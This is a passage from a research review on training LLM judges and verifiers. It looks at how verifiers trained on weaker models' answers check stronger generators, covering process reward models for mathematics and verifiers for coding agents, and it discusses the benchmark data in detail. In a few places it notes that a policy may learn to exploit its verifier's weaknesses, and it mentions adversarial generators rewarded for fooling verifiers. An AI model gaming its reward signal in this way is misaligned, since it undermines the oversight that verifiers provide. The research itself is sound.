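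By this estimate, unfamiliarity accounts for roughly 70% of the weak-trained judges' loss in accuracy. The calculation assumes that unfamiliarity reduces accuracy equally in both directions, which can't be confirmed from four accuracies. It attributes more of the loss to difficulty than the earlier method did, because that method attributes the whole benefit of retraining to familiarity. Strong answers may also be better training material in general. For example, they may contain fewer obvious slips, so a judge would have to learn to spot subtler errors.

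### Updating a judge instead of replacing it

Training a new judge for every generation of models takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training. They gave judges already trained on weak answers with DPO one more pass over the data, with strong answers. The update took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge.

The paper says the update almost removes the advantage of training from scratch for two of the three judges. Its figure lists refresh advantages of 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, zero for Ministral-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and the text interprets these as the benefit still to be had from a new judge. The raw scores show that they are the updated judges' gains over the weak-trained ones:

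| Base model, trained with DPO | Weak-trained | Updated | Strong-trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The update achieved about half of the possible gain in accuracy on strong answers for Llama-3.1-8B, a sixth for Mistral-24B and none for Ministral-8B. A second setting, which let the judges move further from their starting point, helped Llama-3.1-8B a little more but left the other two less accurate on these answers than before the update.

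Part of the problem may be that the update reused questions the judges had already seen three times. On strong models' answers to those questions, Ministral-8B improved by 3.0 points and Mistral-24B by 3.3. On new questions, Ministral-8B did not improve and Mistral-24B improved by 0.7 points. The extra pass may have taught these two judges more about those questions than about strong models' errors. An update that used new questions or ran longer might do better.

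Singh and colleagues also conclude that continual training gives a better balance between old and new models. The updated Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B judges did have similar accuracy on weak and strong answers, but mainly because they were worse on strong answers than judges trained from scratch. On weak answers, the updated Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B were about half a point better than judges trained from scratch, and Ministral-8B was 1.9 points worse. Training from scratch worked better overall in this experiment, although it also involved almost three times as much training on strong answers.

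### New questions

To measure the effect of new questions separately, Singh and colleagues tested each judge on fresh answers to questions from its training data and on answers to questions it had never seen. The same models generated the answers in both tests. The judges were less accurate on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points.

Judges trained on weaker models' answers lost an average of 4.6 points on new questions and 3.6 points on new generators. New questions caused the larger drop in five of nine settings. The untrained base models' scores on the old and new questions were within 1.7 points of each other, so the new questions weren't simply harder. Judges may remember the right answers to training questions, which would let them choose correctly without following the reasoning.

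The losses from new questions and stronger generators can add up. With SFT+DPO, the weak-trained Mistral-24B scored 76.9% on weak models' answers to familiar questions and 65.2% on strong models' answers to new ones. About half of that 11.7-point fall appeared with the change of questions alone, but a developer who saw only the total might blame the new generators for all of it. Testing on questions from training can also overstate the gain from fresh data. With SFT+DPO, fresh data appeared to improve Ministral-8B by 10.9 points on those questions, compared with 7.6 on new ones.

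In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges trained from open models. These judges matched or surpassed GPT-4 on tests that resembled their training data, but generalised less well.

### Multiple-choice questions

The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues trained only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The weak generators got 35% to 43% of their answers right, and the strong ones got 56% to 69%. Judges trained on weak generators' answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong generators' answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. In all six settings, judges trained on strong generators' answers again did better on strong answers than on weak ones, but by at most 2.0 points.

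Retraining gained the judges more than they had lost, and most of the gain seems to have come from better training material. On average, judges trained on strong models' answers beat those trained on weak models' answers by 2.7 points on strong answers and 0.7 on weak ones. If better material helps equally on both kinds of answer, and familiarity helps on strong answers as much as it hurts on weak ones, then better material accounts for 1.7 of the 2.7 points and familiarity for 1.0. For mathematics, the same calculation gives 1.5 points for better material and 2.6 for familiarity.

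Singh and colleagues suggest that changing the generator matters less for questions that test knowledge than for those that require long reasoning. This is plausible because a long derivation has more places where an unfamiliar kind of error could occur. But the MMLU-Pro judges also trained on a seventh as many examples, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Larger gaps and other verifiers

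The strong generators in these experiments were only modestly stronger than the weak ones. Even the best of them failed on half of its attempts at the mathematics problems, and all nine models appeared within nine months. Most of the strong generators in the training data were also newer or larger relatives of the weak ones, as Qwen2.5-7B is of Qwen2-7B, so the two groups' errors may have been fairly similar. The results don't show what happens when a verifier trained on such models checks one that rarely fails.

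*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also found that verifiers trained on solutions from PaLM 2-S, an early Google model, could check the work of stronger generators. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that training judges on weaker models' answers improved their performance on stronger models' answers by 19 points. A verifier that transfers well can still be less accurate than one trained on fresh data.

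The way a verifier works also affects how well it transfers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared ordinary reward models with scores derived from a model trained with DPO to prefer better answers. When the test answers came from different models than the training answers, the DPO-based scores were consistently less accurate. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) used GPT-4.1's outputs to develop short verifier programs. These often worked on other models' outputs, including those of the newer GPT-5.4, though in a few cases they brought no improvement or did slight harm. A program that checks a requirement directly is probably less dependent on how a particular model writes.

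A judge's scores can also stay calibrated on answers from a new model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge calibrated on answers from four models had a calibration error of only 0.074 on a fifth model's answers, even as that model changed during training. However, the fifth model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so this did not test the judge on a stronger generator.

Singh and colleagues report one accuracy for all kinds of error, so we can't tell from their results whether judges trained on weaker models' answers fail mainly on coherent reasoning from a false premise, as Zhou and colleagues' account of strong models' errors would suggest, or do slightly worse on every type. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) breaks down the results in more detail for a verifier of computer programs. The verifier rejected 91% of programs with kinds of planted error it had trained on,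 84% of those with kinds it hadn't, 79% of faulty programs from a generator excluded from training, and 74% of programs with natural errors by independent systems. The other models in the comparison showed the same downward trend, so some of the less familiar errors may also be harder to catch.

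## Verifiers for step-by-step mathematics

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it can learn to locate one false step among many sound ones. Researchers have collected training examples for these models in several ways, and have applied the trained verifiers to harder problems, to solutions from stronger generators, or to both at once. The effects of the two changes need to be separated, because a verifier may fail on Olympiad problems just because the mathematics is too hard for it.

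### Learning from the generator's own solutions

Early verifiers learned from the mistakes of the same model they later checked. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 grade-school problems from a new dataset, GSM8K, then trained verifiers on solutions those models generated. Using a verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions improved accuracy about as much as making the generating model 30 times larger.

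With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to 400, and then fell, probably because larger pools more often contained a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly. A small verifier worked surprisingly well with a large generator. The researchers took this as a sign that verifiers often relied on rough cues to separate one generator's right solutions from its wrong ones. Such cues may not work on another generator's solutions.

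### Choosing the most convincing mistakes

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label individual steps. The result was PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, all written by one generator based on GPT-4. A solution with an obvious slip teaches a verifier little, so for about 95% of the labels the team chose solutions in a repeating cycle:

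1. The generator writes many solutions to each problem, and a program checks their final answers.
2. The current verifier scores the solutions.
3. Labellers receive the highest-scoring solutions among those with wrong final answers, and mark each step up to the first error.
4. The team retrains the verifier on all the labels collected so far.

The verifier's score for a solution is the product of the probabilities it gives to each step being right. This product can't exceed its smallest factor, so if a wrong solution scores 0.9, the verifier gave at least 0.9 to every step, including the false one. The labeller will therefore find an error that the verifier confidently accepted. Under the usual classification loss, a wrong step also changes the verifier in proportion to its score, so a false step scored at 0.9 counts nine times as much as one scored at 0.1.

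Measuring the benefit of selecting solutions to label would have been too expensive with human labellers, so Lightman and colleagues used their large verifier to label solutions and trained much smaller verifiers on those labels. A small selector scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. Based on the slopes of fitted lines, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random choice. The result for the largest selected set fell slightly below its line, perhaps because the set lacked variety.

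The team also tried retraining the selector between rounds, as they had done when collecting the real data. Retraining was unstable and did not produce better verifiers. The simulation therefore supports choosing convincing errors, but not retraining the selector between rounds.

In the simulation, the same generator wrote the training and test solutions, so the results don't show whether training on convincing errors prepares a verifier for a stronger generator. It might, because selecting convincing errors leaves out obvious slips and keeps errors more like those Zhou and colleagues found in strong models' answers. The generator wasn't rewarded for fooling the verifier, unlike the adversarial generators discussed in a later section.

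### When a model decides which steps are wrong

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a second model, the completer, which finishes the solution eight times from a given step. If at least one attempt reaches the known answer, the step counts as good; otherwise it counts as wrong.

The label therefore depends on the completer's ability as well as on the step. Suppose the step is sound and the completer reaches the answer from there with probability q. The chance that the step is wrongly labelled as an error is

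(1 − q)⁸.

Suppose a step is labeled good if at least one of eight independent completions from it reaches the right answer, and each completion from a sound step succeeds with probability q. A sound step is then labeled bad 6% of the time if q is 0.30, and 66% of the time if the problem is so hard that q is 0.05. A false step is labeled good 34% of the time if the completer recovers from the error in 5% of its attempts. A more capable completer mislabels fewer sound steps, but it may also recover from more false ones and so label them good.

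Wang and colleagues checked the method on 160 hand-labelled steps from GSM8K. With four attempts per step, labels were 86% accurate with a 70-billion-parameter completer and 85% accurate with a 13-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell when the larger model made more attempts, apparently because more false steps led to the right answer by luck. Labels were also noticeably worse when the completer hadn't trained on the questions it was completing.

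These problems are likely to get worse as the mathematics gets harder. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked solutions from twelve models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, and 51.8% on the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. A method that judges steps by whether they lead to the right answer will tend to approve these faulty steps.

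### The same problems, another generator

A process reward model can also guide a generator while it writes. At each step, the generator proposes several continuations and the verifier selects which ones to pursue. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* with several public verifiers and two generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama-3.1-8B, search guided by Math-Shepherd and by two verifiers from the open-source project RLHFlow could do worse than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. Search guided by verifiers from the Skywork and Qwen teams improved as the generator wrote more candidates.

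Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models generalise poorly across generators. But the weaker verifiers started from Mistral or Llama models, and the better ones from Qwen2.5-Math, a family built for mathematics. The team acknowledge that the choice of base model may matter. The Qwen verifiers were trained on solutions by Qwen models and still helped Llama-3.1-8B, so a verifier can still help a generator whose solutions it wasn't trained on.

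The two RLHFlow verifiers allow a closer comparison because both started from Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained on solutions by a version of Mistral-7B, which averaged 237 tokens, and the other on solutions by DeepSeekMath-7B, which averaged 333. Search guided by the DeepSeekMath-trained verifier used nearly twice as many tokens as search guided by the other. In one example, the problem was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The Mistral-trained verifier gave a score of 0.87 to a step proposing 660, which is incorrect, while search guided by the other verifier reached the correct answer, 2220.

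*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) included the same two verifiers in a best-of-64 test on 500 MATH problems. The verifier trained on Mistral's solutions scored higher on answers from another version of Mistral-7B (30.2% to 25.2%). The one trained on DeepSeekMath's solutions scored higher on answers from Llama-3.1-8B (55.8% to 50.6%) and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B (73.0% to 71.2%). Because the problems were the same throughout, the reversal suggests that a verifier does better when it has been trained on solutions from a similar generator. The evidence from Llama-3.1-70B is weak, because the verifier trained on Mistral's solutions was slightly ahead with only 4 or 16 candidates.

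Yuan and colleagues also trained their own verifiers on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, marked only by final answer. The verifier is itself a language model, and its score for a step is

β log(p_trained / p_original),

where the two probabilities are those that the model gives to the step after and before training, and β is a constant. This yields step scores without step labels. On a single attempt, the three generators solved 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the problems. The table shows how accuracy changed when the verifiers chose among 64 answers instead of 4:

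| Verifier's training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, on pairs of right and wrong answers | 18.6 → 28.8 | 54.0 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 72.2 |
| Right/wrong classification | 18.8 → 28.0 | 52.6 → 53.0 | 70.6 → 67.2 |
| Classification, balanced within each question | 17.6 → 26.2 | 52.6 → 54.6 | 69.4 → 72.0 |
| KTO, which learns from unpaired answers | 15.6 → 18.6 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 72.6 → 67.2 |

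With the strongest generator, two of the verifiers did worse when given more candidates, even though a right answer was more likely to be among them, so they were picking wrong answers over right ones more often. Both had been trained on unbalanced data. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question removed the decline, but balancing only the dataset as a whole did not, possibly because a verifier trained on unbalanced questions partly learns which questions are easy, which does not help it choose between answers to the same question.

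How the team assembled the training data thus made a large difference, even though all the answers came from the same weaker model. Replacing half of them with answers from the untuned Llama-3.1-8B brought no overall gain. No verifier in this set was trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, so the experiment can't show how much that model's errors would have helped.

Wang and colleagues had more success with stronger generators. They trained verifiers on solutions from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and these verifiers improved on majority voting for three generators with 34 to 70 billion. On MATH, the verifier raised accuracy from 39.4% to 44.5% for LLaMA2-70B and from 45.4% to 47.0% for DeepSeek-67B. The transfer may have been easier than usual because all these generators had been trained on the same set of solutions, and so probably produced similarly written ones.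 The verifiers were also large, with 34 or 70 billion parameters. Pairing a small verifier with a large generator gave worse results than majority voting.

The same group found that PRM800K was less useful than their automatic labels for checking LLaMA2-70B's solutions to MATH problems. They attribute this to differences between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models, although their dataset was also four times larger. If they are right, training on a stronger model's answers can also leave a verifier poorly suited to checking a weaker model's answers.

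A generator can also become stronger through training. Wang and colleagues used their verifier as the reward to train a Mistral-7B policy. Before this training, choosing the solution the verifier scored highest out of 256 beat majority voting by 2.2 points on MATH and 3.2 points on GSM8K. Afterwards, it trailed by 1.2 points on MATH and led by only 1.0 point on GSM8K. The team suggest that the original verifier was no longer good enough for the improved policy.

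The policy may also have learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a second verifier, which scored only whole solutions and hadn't supplied the rewards, went from beating majority voting by 1.3 points on MATH to trailing it by 1.0. Majority voting had become harder to beat. An obvious response is to retrain the verifier as the policy improves, as later proof-checking systems do.

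### Harder problems

On ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, Zheng and colleagues compared how well trained process reward models and general models that received only a prompt could find the first faulty step, if there was one. The table gives their F1 scores:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
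| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The falling scores from GSM8K to the two Olympiad-level sets don't show how well verifiers check a stronger generator's solutions to the same problems. The generators do get stronger, because Zheng and colleagues dropped the less accurate models from the Olympiad-level sets, but the problems also get harder. The solutions are longer too, so the first error could be at more steps. The experts also disagreed more, with the first three annotators agreeing on 67% of the faulty GSM8K solutions and 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions.

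Comparing two verifiers on the same solutions is more informative. Skywork-PRM-7B and the verifier trained on PRM800K both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They scored about the same on GSM8K, but the PRM800K verifier scored 23 points higher on Omni-MATH. Because both judged the same solutions, the gap must come from their training. Skywork's training solutions came from a Llama-2 model and the Qwen2-Math series, while PRM800K combines GPT-4's solutions, convincing errors and human labels.

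Any of these differences could explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues mainly suspect automatic labeling, which depends on the model that completes the solutions and often marks faulty steps as correct on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of human and automatic labels supports this explanation. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also supports it. In that paper, a verifier trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 score on ProcessBench, and the best verifier compared was a Qwen model with large-scale step-level supervision.

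*Hard2Verify*, by Pandit and colleagues, tests verifiers on frontier models' solutions, which is closer to current use. They tested 29 critics and process reward models, and most of the open ones lagged behind the closed ones. These verifiers differ in size and ability as well as in training data, so the test shows how hard frontier models' errors are to catch but not whether training on newer negative examples would help.

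Other experiments show that verifiers can carry over to harder problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained process reward models on the easier levels of MATH and used them on the harder levels. With a verifier ranking 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% on 500 MATH problems, although the human supervision covered only the easier levels. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used grade-school problems to train verifiers that write out their reasoning. These verifiers raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6%.

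Both experiments made the problems harder, but neither was designed to test a stronger generator. They also measured success by best-of-N accuracy, which requires a verifier to pick out a correct solution to a hard problem but not to find where the other solutions went wrong. This may be why these results look so much better than those on ProcessBench.

Lightman and colleagues likewise kept their generator and changed the questions, using recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams. Their process reward model chose the right answer to 72.9% of the questions, compared with 61.3% for majority voting. The advantage was largest on the AMC mathematics competitions, where the process reward model scored 53.2% and majority voting scored 32.8%.

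Training errors may not need to come from ordinary mathematics. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes step verifiers trained on formal reasoning tasks, where software can check every step exactly. These verifiers improved results on mathematics, logic and other reasoning tests written in ordinary language. Accurate labels may therefore make up for some difference between the errors a verifier is trained on and those it later has to catch.

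### Hard negatives from misplaced steps

PRISM, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, creates extra negative examples from sound solutions by presenting a later step too early. They considered other sources but expected problems with each. Steps from unrelated problems would be too easy to reject, artificial changes could leave traces, and errors from an adversarial model would need extra filtering or human checks.

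PRISM also uses a pairwise training objective. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, more training on the enlarged data with the usual objective cut the share of wrong steps accepted by only 2 points. The pairwise objective without the extra negatives cut it by about 8. The full method, which also introduced the harder pairs gradually, cut it by the 22 points mentioned earlier. Misplaced steps therefore seem to help mainly when the verifier has to compare them directly with the right step.

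Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs in which the verifier already prefers the wrong step, because they consider such pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. Lightman and colleagues looked for this kind of confident mistake. The labels may partly explain the difference. Lightman and colleagues' labellers had confirmed each error, while a step that comes too early may be true and even a reasonable shortcut.

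Along with this improvement, the share of correct steps that the verifier accepted on PRMBench fell from 95.4% to 87.3%. On ProcessBench, the verifier found more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. On the Omni-MATH set, for example, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 57.8% on faulty solutions but fell from 83.4% to 72.6% on correct ones. The F1 score rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K, hardly changed on MATH, and fell by one to two points on the two harder sets. These detailed results support the abstract's claim of better F1 on PRMBench but not on ProcessBench.

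PRISM was more useful for choosing and guiding solutions. It improved best-of-N accuracy for Qwen generators and especially for Llama-3.2-3B, whose family had not supplied the verifier's training data. This is evidence that PRISM helps with an unfamiliar generator, but Llama-3.2-3B is too small to show whether it helps with a stronger one. Agrawal and colleagues also used the verifier as a reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Using its scores instead of the original verifier's raised the policy's accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K but lowered it from 5.0% to 4.0% on Olympiad problems.

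## Verifiers for coding agents trained on mixed sources

A coding agent receives a software repository and a description of a problem, such as a bug report. Over dozens of turns it reads files, edits them, runs commands and responds to the output. When it submits its changes, a program runs tests that the original code failed and labels the attempt as solved or unsolved. A verifier trained on transcripts with these labels can judge attempts at problems that lack good tests.

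Running tests is an easy way to label attempts, but the labels are sometimes wrong. Shum and colleagues point out that tests from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported problem, so a correct fix may be labeled a failure. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because these typically had unfair tests or vague descriptions.

Transcripts are also long. A version of the verifier with room for 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts in the test, and its picks from 32 attempts solved 67.4% of the tasks. With room for 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and its picks solved 74.4%.

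### The agent's own attempts or another model's

Shum and colleagues trained verifiers to check two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. They trained the verifiers on attempts by the agent itself (on-policy), by Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy), or a mixture of the two. To test the verifiers, they had each agent make 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from Python projects.

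| Agent | Training attempts | AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-32 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | On-policy | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Flash | Off-policy | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Flash | Mixed | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Max | On-policy | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Max | Off-policy | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Max | Mixed | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Every verifier improved on a single attempt, which solved 51.6% of the tasks for Flash and 67.0% for Max. Claude's attempts were almost as useful for training as the agent's own. The verifier trained on the mixture had the best AUC for both agents and by far the best calibration for Flash. For Max, however, the on-policy verifier had the lowest calibration error, and the mixture verifier had the lowest best-of-32 accuracy.

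Differences this small in best-of-32 accuracy may be due to chance. The 0.8-point gap between the on-policy and mixed verifiers for Max is four of the 500 tasks. If two equally good verifiers pick attempts with different outcomes on 40 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of unsolved to solved attempts in the training data. Best-of-32 accuracy for Max was 69.4% at two to one, 71.8% at four to one and 70.6% at eight to one, which looks more like noise than a trend.

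The agents' attempts vary too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve configurations. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same configuration ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This variation affects comparisons of verifiers less, because the verifiers choose from the same attempts, but a new set of attempts could still change their ranking.

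The mixture's lead in AUC is more consistent, at about 0.02 for both agents. But Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all 16,000 attempts together, so a verifier can raise it by recognising easy tasks. They also don't give the sizes of the three training sets, so the mixture may have been larger as well as more varied.

### An earlier experiment with a weaker agent

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first released in December 2024, had already compared the same kinds of training data. The agent, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. The figure rose to 27% when a verifier chose among eight attempts, having been trained on a mix of the agent's own attempts and attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A verifier trained only on the GPT-4o and Claude attempts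 levelled off at around 22%, and training only on the agent's own attempts brought what Pan and colleagues call a moderate but limited improvement. A perfect verifier would have reached 37.8%.

The mixture's advantage may again come partly from having more data. Pan and colleagues had 443 solved attempts by the other models and 875 by their own agent, and they added as many unsolved attempts as solved ones from each source. If each verifier used all the data of its kind, the off-policy one had 886 examples, the on-policy one 1,750 and the mixed one 2,636. Because each source was balanced separately, the mixed verifier could not learn to predict success from which model wrote an attempt.

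### Quantity, balance and choice of tasks

Verifiers trained on too few examples can get worse as they choose from more attempts. In Shum and colleagues' experiments, verifiers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally made better picks when they had more attempts to choose from, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes made worse ones. OpenAI's early mathematics verifiers had similarly got worse when choosing from very large pools of solutions.

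The reason is that a single wrong attempt with a freakishly high score decides the pick. If each of w wrong attempts has a probability ε of outscoring every right one, and these events are independent, the chance of a bad pick is

1 − (1 − ε)ʷ.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and ε is 2%. With four attempts, about two are wrong, and the chance of a bad pick is 4%. With 32, about 16 are wrong, and the chance rises to 28%. The extra attempts add little benefit, because four already include a right one 94% of the time.

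Shum and colleagues attribute these high scores to attempts unlike any in the training data. But the small training sets drew on the same models and task collections as the large ones, so they included examples from the agent being checked, just too few of every kind. More data also improved calibration. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

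Task variety had mixed effects. Combining two task collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, raised AUC for Flash to 0.813, from 0.776 and 0.781 with each alone. But a third collection, SWE-rebench, gave 0.814 by itself, and adding the other two lowered AUC slightly, to 0.807. The same pattern held for Max.

Balance in the training data matters most when the verifier supplies rewards. In Shum and colleagues' comparison, a policy's training collapsed when its rewards came from a verifier trained only on Claude's attempts, but succeeded with a verifier trained on a mixture. The off-policy data may not explain the collapse, because the first verifier also trained on a single task collection and on four unsolved attempts for each solved one, whereas the second had two solved attempts for each unsolved one.

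The separate experiments on Max suggest that the change in balance hurt calibration more than the change in the source of attempts. Changing the balance in this way raised the calibration error from 0.121 to 0.299, while replacing the mixture with Claude's attempts raised it from 0.082 to 0.145. Neither change lowered AUC by more than 0.023, so the 0.095 gap between the two reward models remains largely unexplained.

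The finished SWE-RM was trained on a carefully chosen mixture of about 100,000 attempts. Adding its score to the test results during reinforcement learning produced a policy that solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained with test results alone. However, the Qwen Team, which helped develop SWE-RM, concludes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy improves.

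### Does mixing prepare a verifier for stronger agents?

SWE-RM's results count against the claim that a verifier must train on the errors of the policy it will check. Training on Claude Sonnet 4's attempts worked nearly as well as training on the agent's own, and training on a mixture gave the best AUC. But Claude Sonnet 4 is a strong coding model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verifier trained on a weak agent's attempts can check a strong agent's, which Singh and colleagues tested with judges. Shum and colleagues don't report training on Flash's attempts and checking Max's, which would have tested this directly.

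The SWE-Gym experiment doesn't answer the question either. GPT-4o, which supplied most of the solved off-policy attempts, solved 5% to 8% of the training tasks per run, compared with about 6% for the agent.

Shum and colleagues later used SWE-Gym's finished verifier to choose among 32 attempts by Max. Its picks solved 65.4% of the tasks, fewer than the 67.0% that Max solved with a single attempt. This may be due to the verifier's 32,000-token limit rather than its being outdated, since SWE-RM did little better with the same limit. The older verifier's AUC was also higher for Max (0.752) than for the weaker agent OpenHands-LM-32B (0.718).

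Better evidence comes from agents outside coding. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) had three models of different strength attempt the same tasks in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. On a customer-service benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 78.9%, Qwen3-Next-80B 41.5% and GPT-5-mini 25.1%.

The verifier compared each new attempt with four successful and four failed attempts at the same task, which is help that most verifiers don't have. Gill and colleagues calculated AUC within each task and then averaged, so recognising easy tasks could not raise it. The columns show whose attempts the verifier checked:

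| Training attempts | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | 0.844 | 0.892 | 0.837 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini | 0.841 | 0.868 | 0.874 |
| Qwen and GPT-5-mini | 0.801 | 0.885 | 0.868 |

The verifier trained on attempts by GPT-5-mini, the weakest model, had an AUC of 0.861 on that model's attempts and 0.776 on those of DeepSeek, the strongest. A verifier trained on DeepSeek's attempts scored 0.051 higher on them, which suggests that unfamiliarity with DeepSeek's attempts caused about 60% of the 0.085 drop. Transfer from the strongest model to the weakest was no easier, since the verifier trained on DeepSeek scored 0.098 lower on GPT-5-mini's attempts than the one trained on GPT-5-mini.

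Training a verifier on attempts from two models improved its performance on a third. Average AUC on an unseen model rose from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 for models in the training data. For DeepSeek, combining the two weaker models' attempts closed about half of the gap between training on GPT-5-mini and training on DeepSeek itself. Gill and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of models, since the tasks stayed the same, but adding a model also added more attempts to the training data.

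A verifier's own policy therefore mattered more here than in SWE-RM's experiment, where the two pure sources differed by less than 0.01 in AUC. This may be because Gill and colleagues trained a small network on numerical summaries of the attempts, whereas Shum and colleagues started from a 30-billion-parameter language model that had already learned a lot about code.

The closest test on strong coding agents is less reassuring. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on 4,238 attempts at SWE-Gym tasks, then had it choose among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Compared with random picks, it gained 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts but lost 8.8 on Opus's. If Opus's errors were merely hard to detect, the verifier should have done about as well as random picks. Its worse result suggests that it relied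 on cues that were misleading for Opus's attempts. However, the test used at most 148 tasks, so the loss amounts to 13 tasks or fewer.

With added data from real coding sessions, labelled by how much of the agent's code survived, the verifier still lost 8.1 points on Opus's attempts. It did better when it also learned to predict 24 features of each session, such as insufficient testing or a user's request for corrections. The best version gained 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 on Opus's, though another version trained with these features still lost 1.2 on Opus's. Learning why attempts fail may help a verifier work on a new agent's attempts, even if it hasn't trained on any of them.

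When choosing from a pool of eight attempts drawn from both models, the best version of the verifier gained 15.9 points. This is much more than it gained on either model's attempts alone, so it may have partly learned to score one model's attempts higher, which would help on tasks that only that model can solve.

Mixing sources also helped critics that advise an agent while it works. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on comments about attempts by CWM-32B, by a Qwen agent, or by both. The critic trained on both improved two Qwen agents by an average of 5.1 points, compared with 4.0 when trained only on Qwen attempts and 3.1 when trained only on CWM attempts. For one of the two agents, however, training only on Qwen attempts was a point better than training on both.

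### A large verifier trained on one generator

*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) instead used a single generator, Qwen3-Coder-480B, for all its data. GPT-5.5 compared about 5,000 pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same problems and explained why the outcomes differed. Hu and Chong trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 further attempts, rewarding each correct verdict.

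On 43,445 attempts at new problems, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after training on the explanations and 78% after reinforcement learning. Accepting every attempt would also have scored 66%, because two thirds of them were successful, so the error-detection rate is more informative. The original model rejected almost none of the failed attempts, while the verifier rejected 62% after training on the explanations and 64% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mainly increased the share of successful attempts it accepted, from 67% to 85%.

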